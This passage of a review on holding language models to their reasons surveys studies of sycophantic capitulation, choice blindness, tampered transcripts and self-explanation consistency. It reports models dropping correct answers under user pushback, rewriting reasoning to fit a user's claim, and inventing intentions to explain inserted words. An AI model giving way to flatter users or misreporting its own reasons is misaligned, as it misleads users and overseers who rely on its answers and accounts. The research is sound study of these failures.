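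*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) derives the same condition. Lee writes *c* for correction and *k* for capitulation, so the break-even point there is c/(c + k). Lee tested four small open models. Each answered a four-option question with a letter, was told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and wrote a reply before answering again. Lee varied the maximum length of the reply, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). The table shows results from two question sets, MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

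| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Accuracy before (%) | Capitulation (%) | Correction (%) | Break-even accuracy (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 59 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 43.2 | 76 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2 | 13.0 | 21.8 | 63 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5 | 12.6 | 43.1 | 77 | +3.8 |
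| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 21.3 | 86 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 49.6 | 93 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6 | 12.8 | 36.8 | 74 | −1.2 |

Letting models reason at greater length mainly raised the correction rate. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, this moved the break-even point from below the model's accuracy to above it, turning a small loss into a gain. A test that cut replies short would have made the same model look merely sycophantic. The only loss with long replies, for OLMo-2 on ARC, is small enough to be due to chance.

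Lee also examined the models' internal activity for signs that capitulation and correction come from a single tendency to change answers. A simple classifier trained on this activity learned to distinguish wrong answers the models would keep from those they would correct. The classifier also helped predict which right answers the models would give up when replies were short, but when replies were long it added nothing to a prediction from the model's confidence alone. Lee then altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it keep its answers, without letting it reason first. This cut capitulation from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut correction from 13.8% to 1.5%. Capitulation and correction seem to be separate when models have room to reason, and an answerable model needs them to be.

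The challenge may have caused fewer of the corrections than it appears. The models gave their first answers as a bare letter, so the reply to the user was their first chance to work through the problem. Lee did not test a neutral instruction to think for 1,024 tokens, which might have produced the same corrections. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) addresses this problem by pairing every challenge with a control that omits the user's line. Across eleven leading models and about 760,000 replays, a model's capitulation rank when the user asserted the opposite answer barely predicted its rank when the user only expressed doubt. A model's capitulation rate therefore depends heavily on the type of challenge.

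A model can also give up a right answer without adopting a wrong one. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the Qwen model switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a simple challenge in 49.7% of cases, and the Llama model did so in 37.8%. Llama also abandoned its answer without settling on another 24 times, compared with 4 times for Qwen. Counting both outcomes, each model lost about 52% of its right answers, so the switching rate alone makes Llama look steadier than it was. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) warns that merging the two outcomes can reverse a comparison, and counts them separately. "I'm no longer sure" is less harmful than a confident error to someone relying on the answer, but the model has still failed to defend a sound reason.

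In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions, with and without a statement that the user believed the wrong answer, and counted uncertain answers separately. Without reasoning, adding the statement turned 12.1% of DeepSeek's correct answers wrong and 18.4% uncertain. Yet no model's overall accuracy fell by more than 5.2 points in any setting, so other answers must have become correct. Reasoning made all three models less likely to switch from a correct answer to an uncertain one, but more likely to switch from an uncertain answer to the user's wrong one.

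Liu and colleagues took their questions from real search queries but wrote the users' beliefs themselves. Li, Tran and Lee also scripted their challenges, and models wrote the arguments in *Who Flips?*. These studies don't show how often models give way when real users object in their own conversations. Real users choose which answers to question, so the break-even calculation should use the accuracy of those answers. In the earlier example, 80% of all answers were right, but only two-thirds of the questioned ones were. With c = 0.1 and r = 0.3, questioning those answers would raise their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, whereas questioning every answer would lower overall accuracy by 2.

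### What happens to the reasons

A changed answer does not show what the model did with its first reason. Li and colleagues report a conversation in which Grok-4.1 correctly answers that the skin is the largest organ in the human body. When the user suggests the liver, the model switches to that answer and justifies the switch by calling the liver the largest *internal* organ, although the question never mentioned internal organs. The model has changed the question to fit the user's answer, without finding a mistake in its first reason.

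In another of their examples, Claude 4.5 answers that Mars is the Red Planet because of the iron oxide on its surface. After the user writes that most people disagree, the model changes its answer to Venus and cites this supposed consensus. In the printed part of its reply, the model does not mention iron oxide, so it neither defends nor withdraws its original premise.

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested how often models rework their reasoning in this way. They asked five models questions about images, such as what time a clock shows or whether a pathology slide has some feature. They then took the questions each model got right and added a user's claim that a wrong answer was correct, either with the question or after the model's first answer. Other models judged whether the model being tested, in its new chain of thought, checked the user's claim against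 the image or conceded to it.

As in Tran's experiment, the models adopted a wrong answer more often when the user stated it plainly than when the user stated it forcefully. When a plain statement came with the question, they adopted the wrong answer 57.9% of the time on average, compared with about 24% when the user expressed strong conviction. The rates at which the reasoning and the final answer shifted to the user's answer differed by only 1.4 points on average, or by 0.8 points when the objection came after the first answer. So when the models gave the user's answer, they usually produced reasoning that supported it and seldom reasoned to the right answer first.

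Models gave up correct reasoning most often on the pathology questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 95.7% of the cases where the user objected to a correct answer. These were yes-or-no questions, so accepting the user's claim meant reversing the answer. On the clock questions, the change usually began in the model's description of the image. For example, a model that had placed the hour hand near the three might now place it near the four. Islam and colleagues treat their findings about where the changes began as exploratory, because annotators agreed less about this than about whether the model had given up its reasoning.

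They also tested whether the reworked reasoning caused the wrong answer. They took cases in which a model had given way under all five forms of pressure, left the user's claim in place, and replaced the model's new reasoning with its earlier correct reasoning. This made 79.2% of the answers correct again on mathematical questions, but only 31.4% on pathology questions. The mathematical result suggests that the answer depends on the reasoning in the context, at least where the task requires a derivation. But correct reasoning often states or nearly states the final answer, so some of the recovery could come from copying. On the pathology questions, models often still followed the user's claim after their own correct reasoning was restored.

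A model can also concede in words and keep its answer. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its long replies to MMLU questions with a phrase such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but gave up only 19.7% of its correct answers. Judged by answers alone, the replies that kept the correct answer would count as successful defences. But a model that tells the user they are right and then repeats the answer they rejected has made two incompatible claims, and the user can reasonably ask which one it stands by.

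A model's correction can be hard for users to recognise. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to people who included a false statement in a request for study materials or academic papers. In 29.4% of these replies, models mixed correction with praise or confirmation. In a study with 300 people, these mixed replies could fail to change readers' mistaken beliefs. The requests did not challenge an earlier answer, but a model's defence of its answer would fail in the same way if users read it as agreement.

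None of these three studies directly measures how often models that keep their answer rebut the objection. In *Who Flips?*, replies that kept the right answer averaged about 1,800 characters, compared with about 1,150 for replies that gave it up, and they contained more phrases such as "I disagree". That is consistent with rebuttal, but length and firm wording don't show that a reply found the flaw in the argument. Islam and colleagues scored whether the model abandoned its reasoning, but not whether it named a faulty step. Huang and Zhang come closer, reporting that one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any work.

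A more direct test would challenge the model with arguments that contain a known error in one step, and have people check whether its reply identified the error. A matching set would contain correct objections to mistakes in the model's own reasoning. A model that answers for its reasons should point out the planted error in the first set and openly withdraw its mistaken step in the second. A model that always held firm or always gave way would fail one half of the test. A model would also fail if it reached the right answer without saying which step was wrong.

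## Do models recognise their own choices and reasons?

Most of the challenges in those experiments described the model's earlier answer correctly, but users can also get it wrong. Suppose the screening model has rejected Ms Okafor for lack of experience, and the recruiter writes, "So you preferred Ms Okafor. What impressed you about her?" The model can't defend or withdraw its actual reason until it notices that the recruiter has misreported its decision. In Brandom's game, players keep score for each other and sometimes make mistakes, so a speaker must sometimes answer, "I never said that." Researchers have altered or misreported the record of people's and models' choices to test whether they correct it.

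### People who justify a choice they did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. For three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. The figure was at most 26% when every later sign of suspicion was included.

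People gave reasons for choosing the wrong face as confidently and in as much detail as they did for faces they had really chosen. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Others described the face they had originally picked, such as by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. It also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly swapped jams and teas, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

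The participants may have noticed more swaps than they reported. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, swapped pictures on a computer screen and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people reported 56.4% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants tried to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Across both stages, they identified 92.1% of the swaps. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures they had not reported. Of the ten people who reported no swaps during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for those pictures anyway.

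The sheet alone is weak evidence, because once people know about the swaps, they can sometimes work out which pairs were affected. But 30 of the 41 had mentioned the changed pictures before anyone explained the trick. This may not account for the much lower rate in 2005. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews with his participants had confirmed that the effect was real and that they were not just afraid to speak up.

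Participants who notice the swap and play along still know which picture they chose and could correct the error if it mattered, unlike those who don't notice. The two groups' justifications may look exactly alike, so a tester should not assume that a model that goes along with a false report failed to detect the error.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the face experiment to choosing the better of two chatbot replies, a task that developers give to both people and models. Fifty people did the task first. On some trials, the next page showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to point this out 91% of the time.

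Wu then gave 200 pairs of replies to fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, most of which now have successors. Each model chose a reply and explained its choice, and this answer stayed in the context. The user's next message took one of three forms.

- Misattribution: the user calmly said that the model had preferred the other reply and asked it to elaborate.
- Control: the user said the same thing but named the reply that the model had really preferred.
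- Social pressure: the user said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the misattribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In a pilot with 100 pairs, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of the misattributions. Wu prints a conversation in which it missed one. The model first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred Response A, it praised the same response as focused and clear, and found fault with Response B. It did not withdraw its first assessment, so it had made two incompatible claims about the same text.

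Social pressure had a far larger effect. The median rate of giving way was 91.4% across thirteen models (a coding error spoiled this condition for the other two). A user's opinion is better evidence here than it would be in arithmetic, because chatbot replies are supposed to satisfy users. Even so, the contrast shows that a model can correct a false report of its choice and still abandon that choice when someone disagrees, so recognising a reason as its own does not ensure that the model will defend it.

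Wu also reports that models accepted misattributions more often when their preference was weak. However, the study counted a preference as strong if the model had picked the same reply as an earlier human rater, and as weak otherwise. A model can disagree with a rater and still be quite sure of its choice, so the result doesn't show that uncertain models are easier to mislead.

In another condition, the models gave only the label of the reply they preferred, without an explanation. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of misattributions, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, although Wu's abstract presents a rise as large as DeepSeek-R1's as the general finding. Six models still caught nearly all the misattributions, and one did better without its reasoning. The label was still in the context, so the models that accepted a misattribution contradicted a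 choice they could have checked. A written explanation may help because it leaves more text that conflicts with the false report. For example, it would be hard for the screening model to explain what it admired about Okafor directly below a paragraph on her lack of experience.

Wu regards success at this task as little more than matching the user's claim against the transcript, which falls short of genuine self-monitoring. This matters less for answerability than for whether models have insight into their own workings, because an official who checks the file before replying "that isn't what I decided" has done what we ask of her. The participants in the face experiment had no record to check, which makes their lapses more excusable than a model's. But a speaker who depends on a record can be misled if someone changes it.

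### Changing the model's own words

A model continues from what it has already written, so software can change a word before the model writes the next one. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, did this to 19 open-weight models in August 2026. The models answered simple factual questions, and whenever one wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf". Cetoli paired each of 100 questions with 100 unrelated words and the phrase "Mandela effect" (a name for false memories that many people share), giving 10,100 trials per model. Three of the 19 models judged each answer by majority vote.

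Models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of their answers, depending on the model. They almost never said that a word had been substituted, doing so in less than 0.1% of answers overall and no more than 1.3% for any one model. Most answers became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, though 12% to 48% were still correct. The hint in "Mandela effect" raised the rate of remarks from 16% to 22%, but it also made more answers incoherent.

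Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln *p* for a word the model gave probability *p*, so less probable words have higher surprisal. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each substitution was higher than in a normal answer to the same question, by 0.06 to 0.54. With a rise of 0.54, the model's next words were typically only 58% as probable as usual (e^−0.54 ≈ 0.58); with a rise of 0.06, they were 94% as probable. The models' uncertainty about what to write next, measured separately, also rose.

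The size of the internal change did not predict whether a model commented on the odd word. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise but commented in 13% of its answers, whereas Qwen2.5-14B had a rise of only 0.18 and commented in 46%. Cetoli concludes that every model registers the tampering internally but almost none can describe it. But the rise alone does not show that models register tampering, because any language model becomes less certain after a nonsensical word, whoever wrote it. To show that the models registered interference with *their own* words, the benchmark would need a comparison with the same odd word in the user's text.

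When the models did explain the odd word, they usually invented an innocent cause. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been "trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-14B blamed a mistake in the user's question. After the software inserted "rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

The apology is sensible, because the word appeared in the model's own reply and slips are far more common than secret substitutions. The explanation is worse, because the model claimed a specific intention that nothing in the conversation supported. This resembles what the participants did when they praised a face they had not chosen, and it would mislead a user who believed the model's account of the error.

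The benchmark probably understates what models can report, because the software kept replacing "the" while they were commenting on the problem. As a result, one wrote of a "typo in hammock". If a model had tried to name "the" as the replaced word, the software would have replaced it there too. Cetoli tested no frontier models, and the largest one tested had about 72 billion parameters. No human checked the judges' verdicts.

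A subtler edit would be more dangerous for someone holding a model to its reasons. If a faulty program changed "the advert lists two years as desirable" to "the advert lists two years as required", the sentence would still read naturally and give the model little sign of the edit. The model could detect the change only by comparing the sentence with the advert. Cetoli describes detection rates as modest in two studies that edited a model's chain of thought and then asked whether anything had changed.

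### Answers labelled as the model's own

If models often can't tell whether they wrote a passage, they may rely on how the context labels it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested how much the label matters. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy and gave a final answer. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

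The model changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. With the answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer. When the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size, the rates were similar, at 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), a study of 19 models, also found judgements biased towards a model's initial choices.

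This weighs the evidence about latitude the wrong way round. Another model's answer is a second opinion, while the model's own earlier answer adds little because the model can make the same judgement again. Seeing its own answer still raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Brandom's terms, the model has treated a commitment as an entitlement. Having given an answer is a reason to defend it or openly take it back, but not a reason to think it more likely to be true.

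The same model gave too much weight to criticism. Suppose it is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

It should therefore keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that when the model's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. In the example, a shift that large would lower the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice moved its confidence by roughly the right amount. When the answer was visible, opposing advice still moved the model's confidence about twice as far as it should have, after the researchers adjusted for the boost from seeing the answer. A model can therefore be too stubborn about an answer because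 it is its own and also too easily moved by an objection, and which tendency is stronger will depend on the conversation.

GPT-4o also showed both tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview favoured its visible answers too, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence because they had no access to the necessary probabilities. All of these models are now old, and the main questions required only a choice, without reasons.

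In a further test, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer in the record with the wrong one. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, the model changed the false answer 74.5% of the time. So it did not just copy whatever the context presented as its own, although in about a quarter of cases it kept an error it had never made. The corrections show that the model could tell the answer was wrong, but not that it recognised the answer as someone else's, which the experiment did not test.

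In *Who Flips?*, models gave up more correct answers when they were told that they had written the opposing argument. Being told this favoured the wrong answer there, whereas in the latitude test it favoured the first answer. Both results suggest that text influences a model more when the context presents it as the model's own work, whether or not the model would have written it in answer to a sincere question.

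### Choices that were never made

Every experiment described so far began with an actual choice and then tampered with it or misreported it. In other cases, a model refers to a choice it has not made. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) illustrates this with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot can say it has thought of an object, answer the questions, and then reveal, say, a hedgehog. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the object may turn out to be a mouse, which fits all the earlier answers equally well. The model had not settled on either animal, and its answers had only ruled out objects that didn't fit them.

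Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, turned this into an experiment with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options, followed by "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The software inserted "DONE" as the model's reply and later prompted the model to say which option it had chosen. The answers were spread across the ten options.

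A model's trained parameters are fixed, so its internal state depends only on the text it has processed. Two runs with exactly the same text up to the final question are in the same state. If one then answers "3" and the other "7", the difference arose when the software sampled the answer, so the two answers cannot both be reports of an earlier choice.

Shkolnikov compared this with games in which a choice did exist. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave about 99.9% of their probability to option 8 when asked. In another version, the software sampled a choice and put it into the context, and the models followed it in about 99% of cases. The models can keep to a choice once there is one. When there was none, they gave different answers to repeated questions. Another group of researchers had interpreted these changes as a belief drifting over time.

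This is one preprint about two models, but the argument from identical states applies to any model that works this way. However, the shared state may still favour some options, just as a person asked for a random number may lean towards 7. A model that writes a hidden chain of thought could also record a number there, and would then have a real secret choice for as long as that text stayed in its context.

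The chatbot in twenty questions is still committed to its answers. If it has said that the object is alive, it can't then name a teapot without contradicting itself. But it was not entitled to claim that it had thought of an object, and the user is unlikely to discover this in a single game, because the object it finally names will fit everything it has said.

### Asking for the reason afterwards

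Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had picked their option. When the software had sampled a choice, their explanations followed that choice, whatever it was. When the prompt had supplied a reason along with the choice (that the option was even-numbered), they repeated that reason. A model can look up a reason already in the context, but otherwise it has to compose one that fits the choice.

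Suppose the screening model writes only "Reject" under Okafor's CV, and the recruiter then asks why. The model replies that the post requires two years' experience. A regenerated reply might cite the cover letter instead. This case differs somewhat from the secret number, because the model had processed the CV before it wrote the verdict, so her lack of experience may have influenced it, as the explanation claims. But the explanation is poor evidence of that influence, since the model could produce an equally fluent one whether or not experience had played any part.

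The recruiter could test this by generating the explanation many times from the same verdict. If the reasons vary, the recruiter can't treat any single explanation as a report of a reason the model had already settled on. If they agree, the model may still be giving the most obvious justification for rejecting anyone with a short CV. A stronger test, borrowed from choice blindness experiments, would change "Reject" to "Shortlist" in the context before asking why. If the model then readily explained how well Okafor suited the post, that would show that its explanations follow the recorded verdict, whatever produced it.

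The model must still answer for a reason it thought of only when asked. But if the recruiter wants a reason that could have shaped the verdict, the model should write the reason before the verdict.

The recruiter should also keep the model's exact words and quote them when raising Mr Lind's case. Wu's results suggest that some models correct a misreported choice more reliably when the conversation includes their own reasoning, which contradicts the misreport. In a new conversation, the model sees only the recruiter's account of what it said before, so it can't check a misquotation against the record in the employer's files.

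## Do stated reasons carry over to new cases?

When Mr Lind's CV arrives, the duty to accept consequences requires the screening model to apply the premise that ruled out Ms Okafor or give it up. Researchers usually study this duty by collecting a reason in one conversation, asking the model related questions in others, and checking whether the answers fit the reason. As in the rewording tests, a poor fit in a fresh conversation shows only that the reason was a poor guide to the model's other answers.

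### Eagles and penguins

Simulatability is how well an observer who has read a model's explanation can predict its answers to related questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly and explains that "all birds can fly". Anyone who reads this explanation should expect the model to say that penguins can fly too.

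If the model answers that penguins cannot fly, it is right, but it has broken its stated commitment to the premise that all birds can fly, because penguins are birds. The correct answer doesn't entitle it to keep that premise. It could resolve the contradiction by adding that it was wrong to say that all birds can fly.

Chen and colleagues score explanations by their precision. Among the follow-up questions that an explanation settles, precision is the share that the model answers as the explanation implies. The explanation "All birds can fly" settles "Can sparrows fly?" but not "Can bats fly?" If an explanation settles six of ten follow-up questions and the model answers five of those six as implied, precision is 5/6, or 83%. A very narrow explanation could easily get high precision, so they also measure generality, which is higher when the settled questions differ more from one another.

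The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, on answering StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, which require several facts, and on choosing the better of two replies to an online post. The models explained themselves either before or after answering. Language models then wrote ten follow-ups to each StrategyQA explanation and six to each explanation of a preference. For StrategyQA, three crowdworkers judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each follow-up.

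In one case, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The reasoning in the first answer is sound, and a reader would have had no warning that the second would contradict it.

Precision on StrategyQA was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. On the preference task, it was 85% to 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% to 93% for GPT-4. Explaining before answering changed precision by only about one point on average, so reasons written first were no better at predicting the model's answers to new cases. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which order did better on which task.

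The researchers also checked that the measure could detect a bad explanation. They took StrategyQA questions that a model had answered correctly and made it justify the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83% to 38%.

### What 80% precision leaves open

A model can reach a precision of about 80% without keeping to its stated reasons. Suppose its explanation says that all birds can fly, and 80 of 100 follow-up questions are about birds that can fly while 20 are about birds that can't. A model that ignored the explanation and gave the true answer every time would score 80%, because the premise and the facts lead to the same answer for birds that fly, such as sparrows. Only the questions about flightless birds, such as penguins, can show whether the model is following its premise or using what it knows about birds.

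Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the answers without seeing the explanation, so their figures don't show how many follow-ups, like the one about sparrows, people could have predicted without it. Researchers who collect both kinds of prediction can calculate the gain from an explanation, which is the accuracy with it minus the accuracy without it. The gain can be negative. Most people would correctly predict that the model will answer "no" for penguins, but reading that all birds can fly could lead them to predict "yes".

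Gain measures whether the explanation gave an observer useful information. Precision comes closer to measuring whether the model meets the duty to accept consequences, because it compares the model's answer with what the premise implies. But a high precision score is weak evidence of this unless the follow-ups include cases where a model without the premise would probably have answered differently.

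The observer's knowledge affects the score too. If an explanation says that omnivores can use chopsticks, Chen and colleagues count it as implying that pigs can, because people know that pigs are omnivores. A model that wrongly believed pigs were herbivores could answer "no" and still be consistent with its own beliefs. This is the scorekeeping problem MacFarlane described, where the score depends on what the scorekeeper thinks follows. Asking the model whether pigs are omnivores would show whether it had abandoned its premise about omnivores or made a mistake about pigs.

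Observers also disagree about which new cases an explanation covers. One model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this settled whether turtles can outlive sharks, since it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others pointed out that the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. The second group is surely right about what the explanation committed the model to, because a method of comparing lifespans doesn't include the lifespans of these two animals.

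Agreement between people was moderate on StrategyQA but only fair on the preference task, so the researchers used GPT-4 as the observer for preferences. GPT-4 was also one of the two models tested, so it may sometimes have predicted its own choices from its own preferences among replies, which would raise its precision regardless of the explanation.

Readers cannot identify the more precise explanations by choosing those that sound right. Chen and colleagues had people rate how plausible each explanation was, and the ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, compared with 0.388 between raters). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the explanations more reliable.

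### Explanations of longer answers

Nobody can predict the exact words of a summary or a paragraph of advice the way they can predict a yes-or-no answer, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, broke each explanation into small units. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event and any quotations, those are two units. A new article tests this explanation only if it contains both a key event and quotations. Precision is the share of the units that appear in the model's summary of that article.

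When people checked GPT-4 Turbo's output, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. In a larger automatic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, news also scored higher in most comparisons, although Llama's after-the-fact explanations scored 0.66 on both tasks. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe their behaviour better on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones.

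The news result may be due in large part to how easily a summary could match the explanations. The researchers told the models to keep the explanations abstract and penalised any mention of the article's topic. Almost any competent summary includes the key event, whether or not its writer promised to. An observer might have predicted much the same thing without the explanation, but the study has no such baseline.

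The medical explanations were more open to being proved wrong, since they tied particular symptoms to particular advice. But they were also harder to score. GPT-4 Turbo correctly divided only 57% of them into units, compared with 96% of the news explanations, and in one case it listed a possible cause as a symptom. Only 52 of the 90 new medical questions contained every patient detail that the explanation mentioned.

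Some of the medical misses may not be faults. A new question can repeat every detail in an explanation and still add a fact that changes what a sensible adviser would recommend. Limpijankit and colleagues imagine a user who gets chest pain during exercise. A model advises the user to exercise less intensely and warm up. If the user adds that they have started taking a supplement high in caffeine, the model may instead tell them to stop taking it.

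As a check on their method, the researchers also had the model write its new outputs with the original explanation in its context. Precision rose to 1.00. They take this to show that the low medical scores come from the model's behaviour and not from the evaluation. It doesn't rule out errors in dividing the explanations, because a model that can copy from an explanation will tend to reproduce whatever the program extracted from it. The check is more interesting as evidence about enforcement, because the model followed the explanation completely when it was in view and fell short only without it. A recruiter who pastes the two-year premise above Lind's CV might get a similar improvement. Neither result would show what the model does when the premise supports a conclusion it has reason to resist.

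### Does reading the explanation help?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, supplied the missing baseline by also testing predictions made without the explanation. They showed 28 volunteers a question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The volunteers had to choose yes or no every time. The original questions came from StrategyQA, and there were seven kinds of follow-up.

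| Kind of follow-up | Correct without the explanation (%) | Correct with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts to the question | 76 | 82 |
| Replaces a key term ("a car" becomes "a sports car") | 76 | 80 |
| Changes a quantifier ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82 | 84 |
| Changes an assumption behind the question | 36 | 40 |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
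| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| All kinds | 61.4 | 63.4 |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, but their evidence is thin when people make the predictions. With 700 predictions in each condition, the gain of two percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.6 points, if we treat the predictions as independent. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than the small gain in accuracy justified.

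The difference between this 63% and Chen and colleagues' 80% is not evidence that the models had become less reliable. Chen and colleagues counted only questions that the explanation settled, whereas Hong and Roth's volunteers had to guess even when it settled nothing. Chen and colleagues also had models write follow-ups to fit the explanation. The prompt for Hong and Roth's freely written follow-ups contained the original question and answer but no explanation, so there was less reason to expect the explanation to be relevant, and it helped least on those follow-ups.

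The volunteers' comments support this reading. They did well when a follow-up depended on a criterion stated in the explanation. One explanation said that programmes offer free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, from which a volunteer inferred that the model thought few pupils were guaranteed lunch. When a follow-up barely differed from the original question, volunteers had usually predicted the same answer already. Sometimes a convincing detail in an explanation led a volunteer to abandon a correct guess.

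Hong and Roth found much larger gains when language models made the predictions. Accuracy rose by an average of about 30 percentage points across all the follow-ups for GPT-3.5, the weaker model, and about 15 for GPT-4.1, the stronger one. But unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to guess, and the researchers counted that as an error. In one typical comparison, GPT-3.5 answered 57% of questions without the explanation and 91% with it. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%.

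If the judge had guessed by coin toss whenever it declined to answer, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to about 85%. The explanation would still have helped, but by 16 points instead of 33. Some other rows in the full results can't be right, because they show more correct predictions than guesses.

A judge's willingness to guess is of some use as a measure, since an explanation should make an observer more willing to commit to a prediction. But a gain for a model judge doesn't imply a gain for people. On the questions that both attempted, the judge's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

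Mayne and colleagues also argued in 2026 that models' explanations of themselves help observers predict what the models will do. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' complaint about low precision, because an explanation can raise an observer's accuracy from 60% to 75% and still mislead them in many of the cases where it seems to imply an answer. For holding a model to its reasons, those cases matter more than average accuracy, because the recruiter relied on the premise and the model did something else.

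### Cross-examination

In these experiments, a language model usually wrote the follow-up questions with few constraints. Villa and colleagues tried to derive them from the explanation more systematically. Their system, Cross-Examiner, extracts facts from the original question and the model's explanation, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. From the charity dinner example, it extracts "the Jewish guest – was – donating items" and "donating items – is – giving items". To write its yes-or-no questions, it first looks for chains like this one, where the object of one fact is the subject of the next, and then for pairs of facts about the same person. If it finds neither, it uses a single fact. It derives the expected answer from the pattern and any negation in it.

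The expected answer is harder to work out when the original model has already contradicted itself, as it did by choosing the Sikh guest. The expected answer is "yes" to the question of whether donating items implies giving them, but "no" to another sample question, which asks whether donating items is giving. The first answer fits the model's reasoning, while the second seems to fit its choice. A model that gave the same sensible answer to both questions would get one of them wrong.

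Villa and colleagues compared their system, Cross-Examiner, with one that just asked a language model for follow-up questions, as Chen and colleagues did. The best version of that simpler method produced a fully usable question 38% of the time, compared with 45% for Cross-Examiner. Averaged over the versions of Cross-Examiner, the share of fully usable questions fell from 38% when it wrote one per explanation to 22% when it wrote three.

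These figures describe the questions. Villa and colleagues did not report how often the model being examined contradicted itself, and their sample was too small for us to learn much about models in general from such a figure.

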